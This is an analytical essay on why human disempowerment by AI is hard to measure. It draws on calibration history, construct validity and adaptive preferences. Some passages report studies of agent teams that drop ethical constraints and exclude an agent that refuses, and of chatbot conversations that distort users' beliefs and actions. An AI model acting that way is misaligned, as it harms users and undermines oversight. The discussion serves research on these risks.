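# The lack of external reference points for measuring how well AI-shaped societies serve human interests

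## What measuring a society's alignment means

Economies, cultures and states are societal systems, large structures of people and institutions that together produce outcomes nobody in particular chose, such as the price of bread, the things people find shameful, or the tax code. Whether such systems serve the people in them is an old political question that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took up more recently. If AI takes over much of the work, thinking and deciding that people now do inside these systems, the systems might keep growing and functioning while serving people less and less. To find out whether that is happening, someone would have to measure how well a society serves its members against an external reference point, meaning a standard that does not depend on the society being judged.

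Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the worry its best-known form in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They released a first version in January 2025, and the conference version followed in July. In section 6.2 of the January version, they write that people who want to prevent a loss of human influence must be able to detect and quantify it. They then admit that many of the systems in question have no external reference point for the degree of alignment, though they still suggest some metrics. It is hard to time a remedy, or to judge whether it worked, if nobody can tell how much influence people have lost.

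### What keeps a society aligned

In AI research, "alignment" usually means that an AI system behaves as its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover societal systems such as a ministry of health as well as AI systems such as a chatbot. They define a system as aligned to the degree that its outcomes satisfy what humans want, individually or collectively. They argue that whatever alignment exists now has causes, and that AI may remove some of them. Because alignment is a matter of degree, this argument doesn't require today's economies or governments to be just or fully aligned, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that they are.

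People maintain some of a society's alignment through deliberate acts, and this is called explicit alignment. For example, shoppers abandon a firm, and it changes its product or closes. Readers drop a magazine whose values they have come to dislike, and citizens vote out a government.

Implicit alignment needs no such intention. It arises because a system cannot function without human labour, thought or cooperation. An employer who needs welders has to pay them enough that they turn up, so welders get some of the economy's money whether or not anybody set out to help them. A creed that forbids eating cannot spread for long, because its followers die. A government that depends on taxes on wages, and on clerks and soldiers who might refuse its orders, has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and more or less willing to cooperate.

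The central step in the argument is that societies have relied on implicit alignment much more than people notice. *Position* says in its lay summary that the alignment of societal systems has been stable *only* because thriving economies, states and cultures needed human participation. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. Explicit alignment would weaken too, since a strike has little force if the employer can do without the strikers. The evidence for the word "only" is thin. A sympathetic commenter on the paper's forum post wanted the empirical claims to be more concrete, and could point to little beyond rentier states (countries whose governments live off resources such as oil). A weaker claim, that human participation is one important support among several, is easier to believe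 and is enough to motivate the measurement problem.

The result would be gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over societal systems step by step as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. Human influence here means how much human choices affect what a system does.

The loss can be relative or absolute. Suppose that over twenty years the average person's real income doubles, while the share of all spending that people (and not AI systems) direct falls from nine tenths to one tenth. This is relative disempowerment, because people are well off but have lost most of their share of influence. It becomes absolute if they lose so much influence that even basic needs or freedoms are no longer secure, say because firms run by AI bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary incomes no longer cover food and housing. The authors think the relative kind could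 turn into the absolute kind, because human flourishing requires resources that are substantial on a global scale. Both descriptions compare the present with some other state or period, called the baseline. The choice of baseline affects the result, since comparing only incomes with those of twenty years earlier would show no loss in the example.

Measuring people's influence over a society is also different from measuring its alignment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models, draws a similar distinction for individuals. On its account, a person's empowerment in a situation depends on their capacity to sense, evaluate and respond, not on whether the world ends up conforming to their values. In a whole society, voters with real power can choose badly, and people with hardly any power might be very well looked after. The researcher Tom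 Davidson defends roughly the second outcome in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so if AI really is aligned, handing decisions over to it could be good for them, and refusing to could be a grave mistake. If Davidson is right, a fall in human influence is not itself a fall in alignment. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this distinction and still treat falling influence as a warning, since they think influence is much of what has kept outcomes tolerable, but the warning's reliability depends on how far they are right about that.

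### An AI model and a state on the same test

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of measurement at the level of AI systems. In one task, AI coding agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so the agents have a reason to treat too few. The researchers run the program on patient records they had held back and count the share of sepsis cases it misses.

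This works because the program's output can be checked against labels in the dataset, which record whether each patient had sepsis. The labels existed before the agents wrote any code, and nothing the program does can change them.

Most things people care about do not come with labels to measure against. For ten other tasks, Shen and colleagues asked AI systems for business proposals, such as a plan to raise the profits of a regional bank, and wanted to know how ethical the proposals were. In place of labels, they used the constitution in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. A second AI model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on eight criteria adapted from that document. To check these grades, people rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had produced them. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.566, which is moderate agreement.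 The score measures adherence to a specification that a developer published, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

The answer key is therefore already less definite, but it still exists and lies outside the system being tested. A test of whether a state serves its citizens has no such key. The national constitution could serve as one, but the state's own legislators and judges amend and interpret it. Another candidate is the record of wrongs that courts and regulators have punished. Shen and colleagues did something similar when they built their business tasks around enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. They warn that such cases are a noisy signal, because they reflect each agency's jurisdiction, resources and political conditions as well as the severity of the harm. That noise is tolerable when testing a chatbot, but the enforcement record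 is part of what is being tested when the subject is the government that runs the agencies.

Researchers also cannot rerun a country as they can an experiment. Shen and colleagues ran each business task 15 times and each software task 50 times, and they could give the same model the same job under two different arrangements.

Statisticians can estimate a state's infant mortality, turnout and median wages quite well. These are indicators, observable quantities that serve as signs of something one cannot observe directly. But they lack calibration, the step that fixes what an instrument's readings mean by checking them against something already known. One can calibrate a thermometer in melting ice because the ice is at zero degrees whatever the thermometer shows. Nobody has a comparable reference point for a state's alignment, so nobody can say how far alignment has fallen if turnout falls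 by ten points.

The definition poses a further difficulty because it judges alignment by outcomes. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues against inferring misalignment from outcomes alone, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Unless somebody fixes the target in advance, he writes, almost any harmful consequence can later be called "unintended", and "misalignment" becomes a name for whatever went wrong. He is writing about AI systems, but the same problem arises with societies. People may starve because the harvest failed or because their rulers did not care, and we cannot tell which from the death toll alone.

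Fixing the target in advance is also hard. Großmann distinguishes a normative problem (what should the target be?), an epistemic one (what do people want, and what will an action lead to?) and a dynamic one (what if the target moves?). The dynamic problem is particularly awkward when people's preferences are adaptive, meaning that they have adjusted to what is available, because satisfying them no longer shows that people are well served. Großmann also considers a reply by the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who accept that values differ and would instead align AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the search for the right values with a search for a fair process. That objection seems right, and a fair process helps less for a society than for a chatbot, since the society's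 own institutions would have to run it.

Researchers have mostly measured things they can check against known answers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reviewed 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. These counts show how little of the field's skill in measurement comes from observing people and institutions. The review is concerned with neglected harm to Black communities, however, and its counts do not show that anyone tried to measure societal alignment and failed.

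### Why aligned AI systems need not add up to an aligned society

Even if tests of individual models can establish that every AI system does what its user wants, that might not show that a society of users and their AI systems will serve the users, so the society itself may still need to be measured.

AI systems can each follow their instructions and together produce a result nobody asked for, because the instructions respond to one another. An owner tells her AI to cut labour costs because a competitor has just done so. The competitor's AI was following instructions too, and a third firm that holds back loses its customers. The share of income that goes to wages falls, although nobody instructed an AI to lower it. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that needs no future technology, in which AI makes submissions to government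 agencies so cheap to produce that their volume paralyses the agencies. Each submission might be polite, accurate and exactly what the sender asked for, so a grader who checked them one at a time would find no fault.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can behave worse in a team than alone. In Shen and colleagues' tasks, teams of agents achieved more of the business goal than a single agent running the same model, but followed the specification less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which receive perfect scores and are more common with single agents, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. On a task about social media growth, the single agent scored 6.53 and the team 3.41. In the transcripts, agents with a narrow sub-problem lose sight of constraints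 on the whole job, and when one agent refuses to take part, the others stop emailing it and carry on, which may explain the teams' lower scores.

Shen and colleagues used a dozen artificial tasks, which are much simpler than an economy, and tested five models without claiming that every model shows the gap. Großmann, who cites the study along with several others for his thesis that alignment does not compose, concedes that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Shen and colleagues could detect the gap because they scored the team and the single agent against the same outside document. Without it, they would have seen only that the teams wrote better business plans.

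The most direct objection came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in the comments under the forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubts that this kind of failure is plausible once developers can align an AI with an individual person at little extra cost. People with such AI would ask it what a proposed arrangement would do to them, and if the answer was total disempowerment, they would choose something else. He thinks this needs no grand coordination, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power. He does worry that some humans will use AI to seize power from others. Davidson similarly guesses that *all* humans losing power despite solved technical alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

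The co-authors' replies in the thread are tentative. One grants that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might turn out to be sufficient, and says the main question is how hard it is to coordinate against a race to the bottom. If it is hard, people might end up in that race even though they see the danger. Another answers that AI is mostly developed and deployed by companies and governments, and that AI aligned to those institutions inherits their aims, which match human interests less well than they seem to. Greenblatt agrees that aligning all AI literally to, for instance, a non-profit's mission would be bad, but expects people with power to notice in time. They disagree largely about how much control individuals have, now and later, over the institutions they nominally run. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that accounts of gradual disempowerment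 assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection concerns whether the decline will happen and doesn't address how anyone would recognise it.

Measuring a society's alignment doesn't require settling much of this dispute. If power ends up with a few hundred people, the economy and the state may be well aligned with them but badly aligned with everyone else, and the rest of the population has the same need to find out. The critics' remedies also depend on measurement. Davidson suggests that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then, with help from powerful AI. Greenblatt expects people to ask their AI for advice. An honest AI adviser might well reason about the question better than its users do, but it would also need something to compare their society with to tell them whether that society serves them worse than before.

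## Why there is no outside standard for whole societies

Four possible outside standards for a society are a society that runs without human participation, a society unaffected by AI, the things people want, and an agreed account of human interests. None is available in a usable form, for different reasons.

### The missing comparisons

Nobody has yet seen a society run without people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025 version) points out that this makes implicit alignment hard to appreciate, since no one has observed its absence. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and the paper argues that the worst regimes in history still depended on humans and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. By the paper's figures, labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so economists cannot use that record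 to learn what happens to a country where the share is 5%. Oil states vary in how much they need their citizens, but they still rely on human officials and soldiers.

The second candidate is a control group, a similar society that AI has not affected. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the loss of human influence would be global, because firms and states that keep humans in charge would fall behind those that do not. A country that declined to use AI would still trade with countries that use it, import their films and arm itself against them, so AI would affect its wages, culture and budget. Differences between early and late adopters may be useful for a while, but they would understate AI's effect. If AI lowers human influence by ten points everywhere and by two more in countries that adopt it early, comparing early with late adopters would show a loss of two points, although the early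 adopters have lost twelve.

One part of a society, such as the courts or the press, cannot serve as an outside standard for another, such as the economy, because these systems influence one another and nothing guarantees that the influence is good for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of the tobacco industry, which used its economic power for decades to shape state policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also shift the harm to another. If a government pays a generous income to everyone who loses their job to AI, a measure of the economy alone would show household finances improving, even though the state would depend less on its citizens and they would depend more on the state.

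Alignment means satisfying people's wants, but culture shapes those wants, so they don't provide a standard outside the society. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western view of individuality and freedom as central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If a culture changes and its members approve of the result, their approval is partly a product of the change, as with adaptive preferences. Kulveit and colleagues reply that we can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is plausible for hunger and early death, but it replaces the question of what people want with the question of what is good for them, and we can't judge that using their definition of alignment.

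Finally, people disagree about how to judge a society. Suppose a reform makes six people in ten better off by one point, on some scale of how well society serves them, and the other four worse off by three points. The majority and the median person gain, but the average falls by 0.6 points. If the four losers were already the worst off, anyone who judges a society by how it treats such people will call the reform a failure. Whether alignment has risen or fallen therefore depends on the rule for combining people's interests, and we could not determine which rule to use by collecting more data. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe the same difficulty with the fairness of algorithms, which they call "essentially contested" because people understand it in several ways that sometimes conflict. They argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes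 about values, and that people should conduct them openly as such.

This last obstacle seems less serious than the other three. A researcher can state a rule and measure by it, or report results under several rules and let readers choose. The missing control group and the dependence of wants on culture remain problems whichever rule the researcher chooses.

### One report, two explanations

A small calculation shows how much trouble a moving standard can cause. Suppose that when a survey asks people how satisfied they are, the answer R equals the quality of the outcomes they get, Q, minus the standard they apply, S:

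R = Q − S

At the start, quality is 8 and the standard is 3, so people report 5. Twenty years later they still report 5. The table shows two histories that fit these reports.

| | Quality (Q) | Standard (S) | Reported satisfaction (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Twenty years later, if nothing changed | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Twenty years later, if both fell by two points | 6 | 1 | 5 |

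Suppose people rate how well their society serves them relative to what they expect, and the average rating stays at 5 from year to year. The society may be serving them as well as it ever did, or it may be serving them worse while they have come to expect less. Both histories fit the ratings, because shifting the quality of service and people's expectations by the same amount leaves the rating unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several sets of values fit the data and more data of the same kind does not narrow them down. A larger sample only makes the average more precise, and another year of surveys adds one more rating but two more unknowns, that year's quality of service and that year's expectations.

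A society may be improving even when its people are full of complaints, because expectations can rise faster than quality. If reported satisfaction fell from 5 to 4, quality might have fallen by one point, or it might have risen by two while expectations rose by three.

To choose between the histories, someone has to measure Q or S in another way or assume something about them. The easiest assumption is that people's standards stayed the same. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a similar problem in physics, raised by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, about the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved. If an undetectable force stretched every object equally, comparing rods would not reveal it. Reichenbach concluded that the statement is neither true nor false, and that physicists adopt it as a rule for using the phrase "equal length".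 One could treat constant standards as the same kind of rule, but that would be a poor choice here, because a drop in what people expect of their society is one of the things we want to detect.

Shifting standards also differ from Reichenbach's force, which is undetectable by stipulation, in that they may leave traces. If quality dropped by two points at once and people took three years to get used to it, an annual survey would show satisfaction dip and recover. But if quality fell gradually, by a tenth of a point each year, and standards followed a year behind, reported satisfaction would stay only a tenth of a point below where it began, which most surveys could not distinguish from noise.

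The formula assumes that quality and standards come in the same units, and nobody has shown that they do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face the same problem in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where the danger from AI depends on its capabilities minus society's capacity to control them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, which makes the difference a conceptual shorthand. R = Q − S is also a shorthand. But the ambiguity appears whenever reports rise with quality and fall with expectations, even if the relationship isn't subtraction.

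### How the thermometer got its scale

The people who built the first thermometers faced a similar circular problem. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid in a tube, they needed to know how the height varies with temperature, but they couldn't check this without already knowing the temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed how they solved this problem, and *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on his book of the same name, sets out the steps.

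In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated his thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The makers lacked fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried many candidates. Around 1600 Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood, and others proposed melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

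They could not use a thermometer to find out which of these were fixed, so they began with something cruder. Touch tells people roughly what is hotter than what. A thermoscope, which shows differences in temperature without putting numbers on them, does the same more consistently. People relied on touch to justify trusting thermoscopes, then used thermoscopes to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but a thermoscope shows a single temperature. Under what Chang calls the "principle of respect", a new standard should agree with the older one as far as is plausible, but may overrule it.

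Boiling water became one of the favourite fixed points for thermometers, but its temperature varies with air pressure, so in 1776 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended a standard pressure. The temperature also varies with the vessel. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.0°C in metal and at 101.2°C in glass. After Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, it did not boil until 112°C. Steam proved steadier, and thermometer makers could use that instead. Then around 1880 John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below the expected temperature without condensing. On Chang's account, the steam point had seemed fixed because the air on earth is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it.

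Even two good fixed points don't determine the readings between them. In the NYU notes, three thermometers agree at 0 and at 100, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature of the mixture. His calculation assumed that each additional degree takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton disputed this, and neither man could check it without a thermometer he already trusted.

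In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault devised a test that needed hardly any theory: he checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than six degrees at around 350°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. His test could show that a type of thermometer was unreliable, but passing it did not prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature. The test also relied on the principle that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation.

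Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People accept an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original.

### What carries over to societies

Measuring people's influence over their society can start from a crude standard, much as measuring temperature did. People have some sense of whether anyone listens to them, and most would agree that the residents of a self-governing town have more say over their lives than the inmates of a prison. Agreement on clear cases like this gives researchers a starting point to respect and later correct. A ranking might also be enough, since detecting a decline requires knowing only that influence is lower than before. The measure could then work like a thermoscope, which shows whether temperature has risen or fallen without giving it a number.

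Even for individual people, researchers disagree about whether anyone could get from there to a true scale. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* describes this debate over measures of happiness and depression. Optimists point to temperature, which people could once only rank as hotter or colder, and expect the same progress with patience. Pessimists such as the psychologist Joel Michell answer that one success does not show that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi thinks the pessimists have not shown that happiness cannot be a quantity, but leaves it to the optimists to show that it can be measured as one.

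The dispute matters for national averages. Suppose the two members of one society answer 5 and 5 on a satisfaction survey, and the two members of another answer 2 and 9. The second society has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If the numbers express only an order, we may replace each with its square root, which preserves that order. The first society then has the higher average, about 2.24 against 2.21. Comparing national averages therefore assumes that the gaps between answers have a definite size.

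The analogy breaks down most clearly with fixed points. A fixed point for societies would be an event that always happens at the same level of alignment. Collapse is perhaps the best candidate, since a society that fails to feed its people has so far not lasted. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account, such societies collapsed because they needed the people they were failing. An economy that ran on AI could continue even if it failed to feed its people. Just as the steam point was reliable as long as the air was dusty, collapse marks a lower limit as long as societies depend on human labour, and AI may remove that dependence.

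Regnault's test partly works for societies. Researchers can apply several measures to the same country and see whether they agree, but agreement means less when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of other programs that do the same, and this agreement would hide that the police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If two thermometers in the same bath differ, at least one is wrong, because the bath has one temperature. But two indices of how well a country serves its people can differ without either being faulty, because they may combine people's interests by different rules.

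Repeated correction is possible in principle, and much of social science consists of it. But the progress from Sanctorius's candle to Regnault's air thermometer lasted from around 1600 to the 1840s, and the nature of heat stayed the same throughout. Societies change while researchers are still improving their instruments. Epistemic iteration is also conservative, as emphasized in the NYU notes, because each round begins by affirming an existing body of knowledge. If what people regard as good service has drifted, the next round starts from the drifted standard. And if the loss of influence is irreversible, a possibility raised in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a later correction will be of little use.

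### Validity without a criterion

Psychologists have worked for decades on measuring qualities that have no reference point, such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes two ways of showing that a test works. In the simpler one, criterion validity, an investigator checks how well test scores correlate with a criterion, an independent measure of what she cares about. An employer, for example, can check an aptitude test against the later performance of the people he hires. In the study of AI agents by Shen and colleagues, the criterion was the record of which patients had sepsis.

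Investigators turn to construct validity when they accept no criterion as fully adequate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs much more support, which comes from the whole pattern of results that a theory of anxiety predicts. Scores should also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of how tense a person is and with other anxiety scales, and should differ between anxious patients and healthy people. They should *not* correlate with social class or career aims, because that would suggest the test was picking up academic ambition.

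They offer the thermometer and intelligence tests as examples of how such a pattern can overturn the standard it began with. The Binet scale first gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. Once the test had other support, psychologists stopped treating disagreement with teachers as evidence against it.

Measurement is still possible without an outside standard. We could trust a measure of human influence over a state if it fell when, in theory, influence should fall, and did not merely track something else. The most obvious risk is that it would track national income, which could keep growing during relative disempowerment. Jacobs and Wallach call this kind of check discriminant validity, and give an example of what can go wrong without it. Some US health programmes chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, as a substitute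 for their needs. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, because Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs. A government that judged its services by how much people used them could make the same mistake, reading falling use as falling need when the services had become harder to reach.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that construct validity requires a test's users to accept roughly the same theory, because otherwise evidence that convinces one will not convince another. This is a problem here because Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Tom Davidson about how far alignment depends on human influence. Davidson could accept that an index tracked influence and still deny that it was evidence of how well society serves people. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also reports that construct validity has received little attention in AI research,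 so AI researchers who take up the problem will have limited practice in their own field to build on.

### Five requirements for a usable standard

A standard for judging a society would need to be independent of that society, stable, sensitive to lost influence, comparable across societies, and hard to manipulate. These are matters of degree, as Jacobs and Wallach say of validity in general, and a standard that does well on one may do badly on another. For example, a list of rights written eighty years ago is stable but may leave out the ways people lose influence to AI.

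A standard for judging a society is independent if the society can change the result only by serving people better or worse. A government's enforcement record is not independent because the government can improve it by closing the enforcement agencies. Satisfaction surveys are more independent of the state, but much less independent of the culture that shaped people's expectations.

With a stable standard, a score means the same thing in 2045 as in 2025, even if the score itself changes. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The sensible conclusion was that the model was unreliable, because we know that experienced teachers do not change so quickly. Nobody knows how fast human influence can change in a society that is adopting AI, so a sudden jump in an index of that influence might be a measurement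 error or a real change.

A sensitive measure has to move when people lose influence, even if everything else is going well. Cronbach and Meehl describe checking this by seeing whether a test responds to a change the investigator already knows about. After brain surgery, patients did worse on the psychologist Stanley Porteus's maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests, and Porteus argued that his test was therefore the better measure of planning. Output per person may be like those verbal tests, because it could stay high even as people lose a lot of influence. However, a measure should not treat all delegation as a loss. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It matters more whether they could still take the decisions back.

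Measures of different social systems need to be comparable because damage can move between systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests separate measures for the economy, culture and politics, such as AI's share of output, the proportion of popular content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. These measures have no common unit. If a generous state income raises people's spending power but makes them more dependent on officials, separate measures would show a gain and a loss, but not which was larger.

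A measure needs to resist manipulation as soon as somebody benefits from a good score. Psychologists have tested this by telling people to answer a personality test so as to look good to an employer, and Cronbach and Meehl treat large changes in the scores as a limit on what the test can show. They make an exception for coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test result, since the higher score is then correct. Similarly, a ministry that starts consulting citizens on every bill, and changes some of the bills in response, deserves a higher score for public influence. But a measure that counts consultations will rise by just as much if the ministry ignores the answers.

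## Using what people want as the standard

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by what humans want, so the obvious way to judge a society is to find out what its people want and see whether they get it. Researchers can ask people, watch what they buy and use, compare their opinions with government policy, or ask them again after they have studied a question together. These methods are more practical than looking for a society without AI. But the society under study influences the results of each one, even before AI begins to write survey answers, and some of the resulting errors are much easier to catch than others.

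### Asking people directly

Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how much control they think they have over the use of AI in their lives. New Space Economy (2025) reports from the survey that 57% felt they had little or no control, and 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. It also reports that 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024, and only 17% were comfortable with the amount they had. Even so, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that 73% were willing to let AI help at least a little with day-to-day activities.

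It is hard to find a baseline for the 57%, because respondents judge their control against how much they think they should have. For the same reason, the rise from 55% to 61% could reflect less control or higher expectations. People can also be wrong about how much control they have. Someone may feel fully in charge without knowing that her bank uses AI to assess loans, while a neighbour who has read a lot about AI may feel helpless even though little in his life has changed. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* includes self-report in its list of signs that people have lost power, which seems right if it is one sign among several.

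Answers about trust in institutions can also shift when a different party takes power. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Between those years, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Perhaps each side was judging the new policies by its own values, or perhaps people trust a government more when their own party runs it. Either way, we can learn very little from the national figure about whether the government had become better or worse at regulating AI.

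Pollsters have begun to ask about something close to gradual disempowerment. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is a forecast, largely about other people, so we can't use it to measure how much of this ability anyone has lost. But it is slight evidence against the idea that the public would never think to look for such a loss.

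### Wants that adjust

If most people in twenty years say they are content with how much influence they have, they may have adjusted their wants to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic argument for this doubt in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. He called such wants adaptive preferences, and on his account people do not notice the adjustment. He distinguished this from deliberate self-discipline, as when a monk trains himself to want less, and from learning, as when someone moves to a city and discovers that she likes it there.

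The distinction suggests testing whether a preference lasts when the other option is available. If someone lowered the branch and the fox then wanted the grapes, his earlier indifference depended on not being able to have them. If a woman has lived in both the village and the city, could go back, and still prefers the city, she has probably learned something. Elster applied this to the Industrial Revolution, which changed what people wanted as well as how they lived. Villagers and their grandchildren might have judged the factory towns by different sets of wants, and a utilitarian who only adds up satisfied wants has no obvious way to choose between those sets.

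The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought this was because very deprived people learn to expect little and stop seeing their condition as something to complain about. He proposed judging a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life.

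Health is relatively easy to check, because a doctor can examine the widows and widowers and compare the results with what they said. No equivalent examination exists for people's influence over a state. Elster's test could be used in principle, but for a whole society it would mean giving decisions back to people and waiting to see whether they wanted to keep them.

Many philosophers object that it is paternalistic for an expert to dismiss people's stated satisfaction as mere adaptation, because the expert puts her judgement in place of theirs. Uma Narayan's essay *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. She argues that these women are not dupes, but know the drawbacks of the practice and what they would lose by defying it, and strike the best bargain they can. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*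 (2009), argues that people often have good reason to act on preferences they have adapted. If a climber loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess, it would be odd to discount her enjoyment because of how she came to it.

I think the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks adaptation is reason enough to ignore what people say, but it is weaker against someone who is only trying to measure how well a society serves human interests.

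A researcher can publish the facts that the widows reported good health and that doctors found them sick, without forcing treatment on anybody. The mismatch is a reason to ask the widows more questions.

### Conversations that people liked

Chatbot use offers a rare chance to compare people's own judgment of an event with someone else's. *Who's in Charge?* makes this comparison for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

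On this definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. "Values" here means deeper guiding principles, not passing preferences. For example, a woman who knows that a developer plans to clear a forest, and who cares about saving it, may let an AI draft her comment to the authorities because she is short of time. If the draft misstates her position, she is disempowered in her action, even though her beliefs are accurate and her value judgements are her own. Losing a skill does not count by itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS can still act on his values as well as before.

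The researchers could seldom tell a user's deeper values from a transcript, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the opportunity a conversation creates for one of these things to happen. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to filter 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, removing those that had negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. On value judgements, for example, a user who occasionally asks for the AI's opinion is a mild case, one who regularly lets it decide what is right or wrong is moderate, and one who systematically hands over moral judgement is severe.

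The researchers checked the ratings against human labels, and over 95% were within one level of them. That is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, since a severe case rated moderate still passes. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that people would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was even rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, the rate varied widely by subject, from under 1% of conversations about software to about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred,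 such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may not come back and tell the chatbot.

Users' opinions came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three dimensions. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own.

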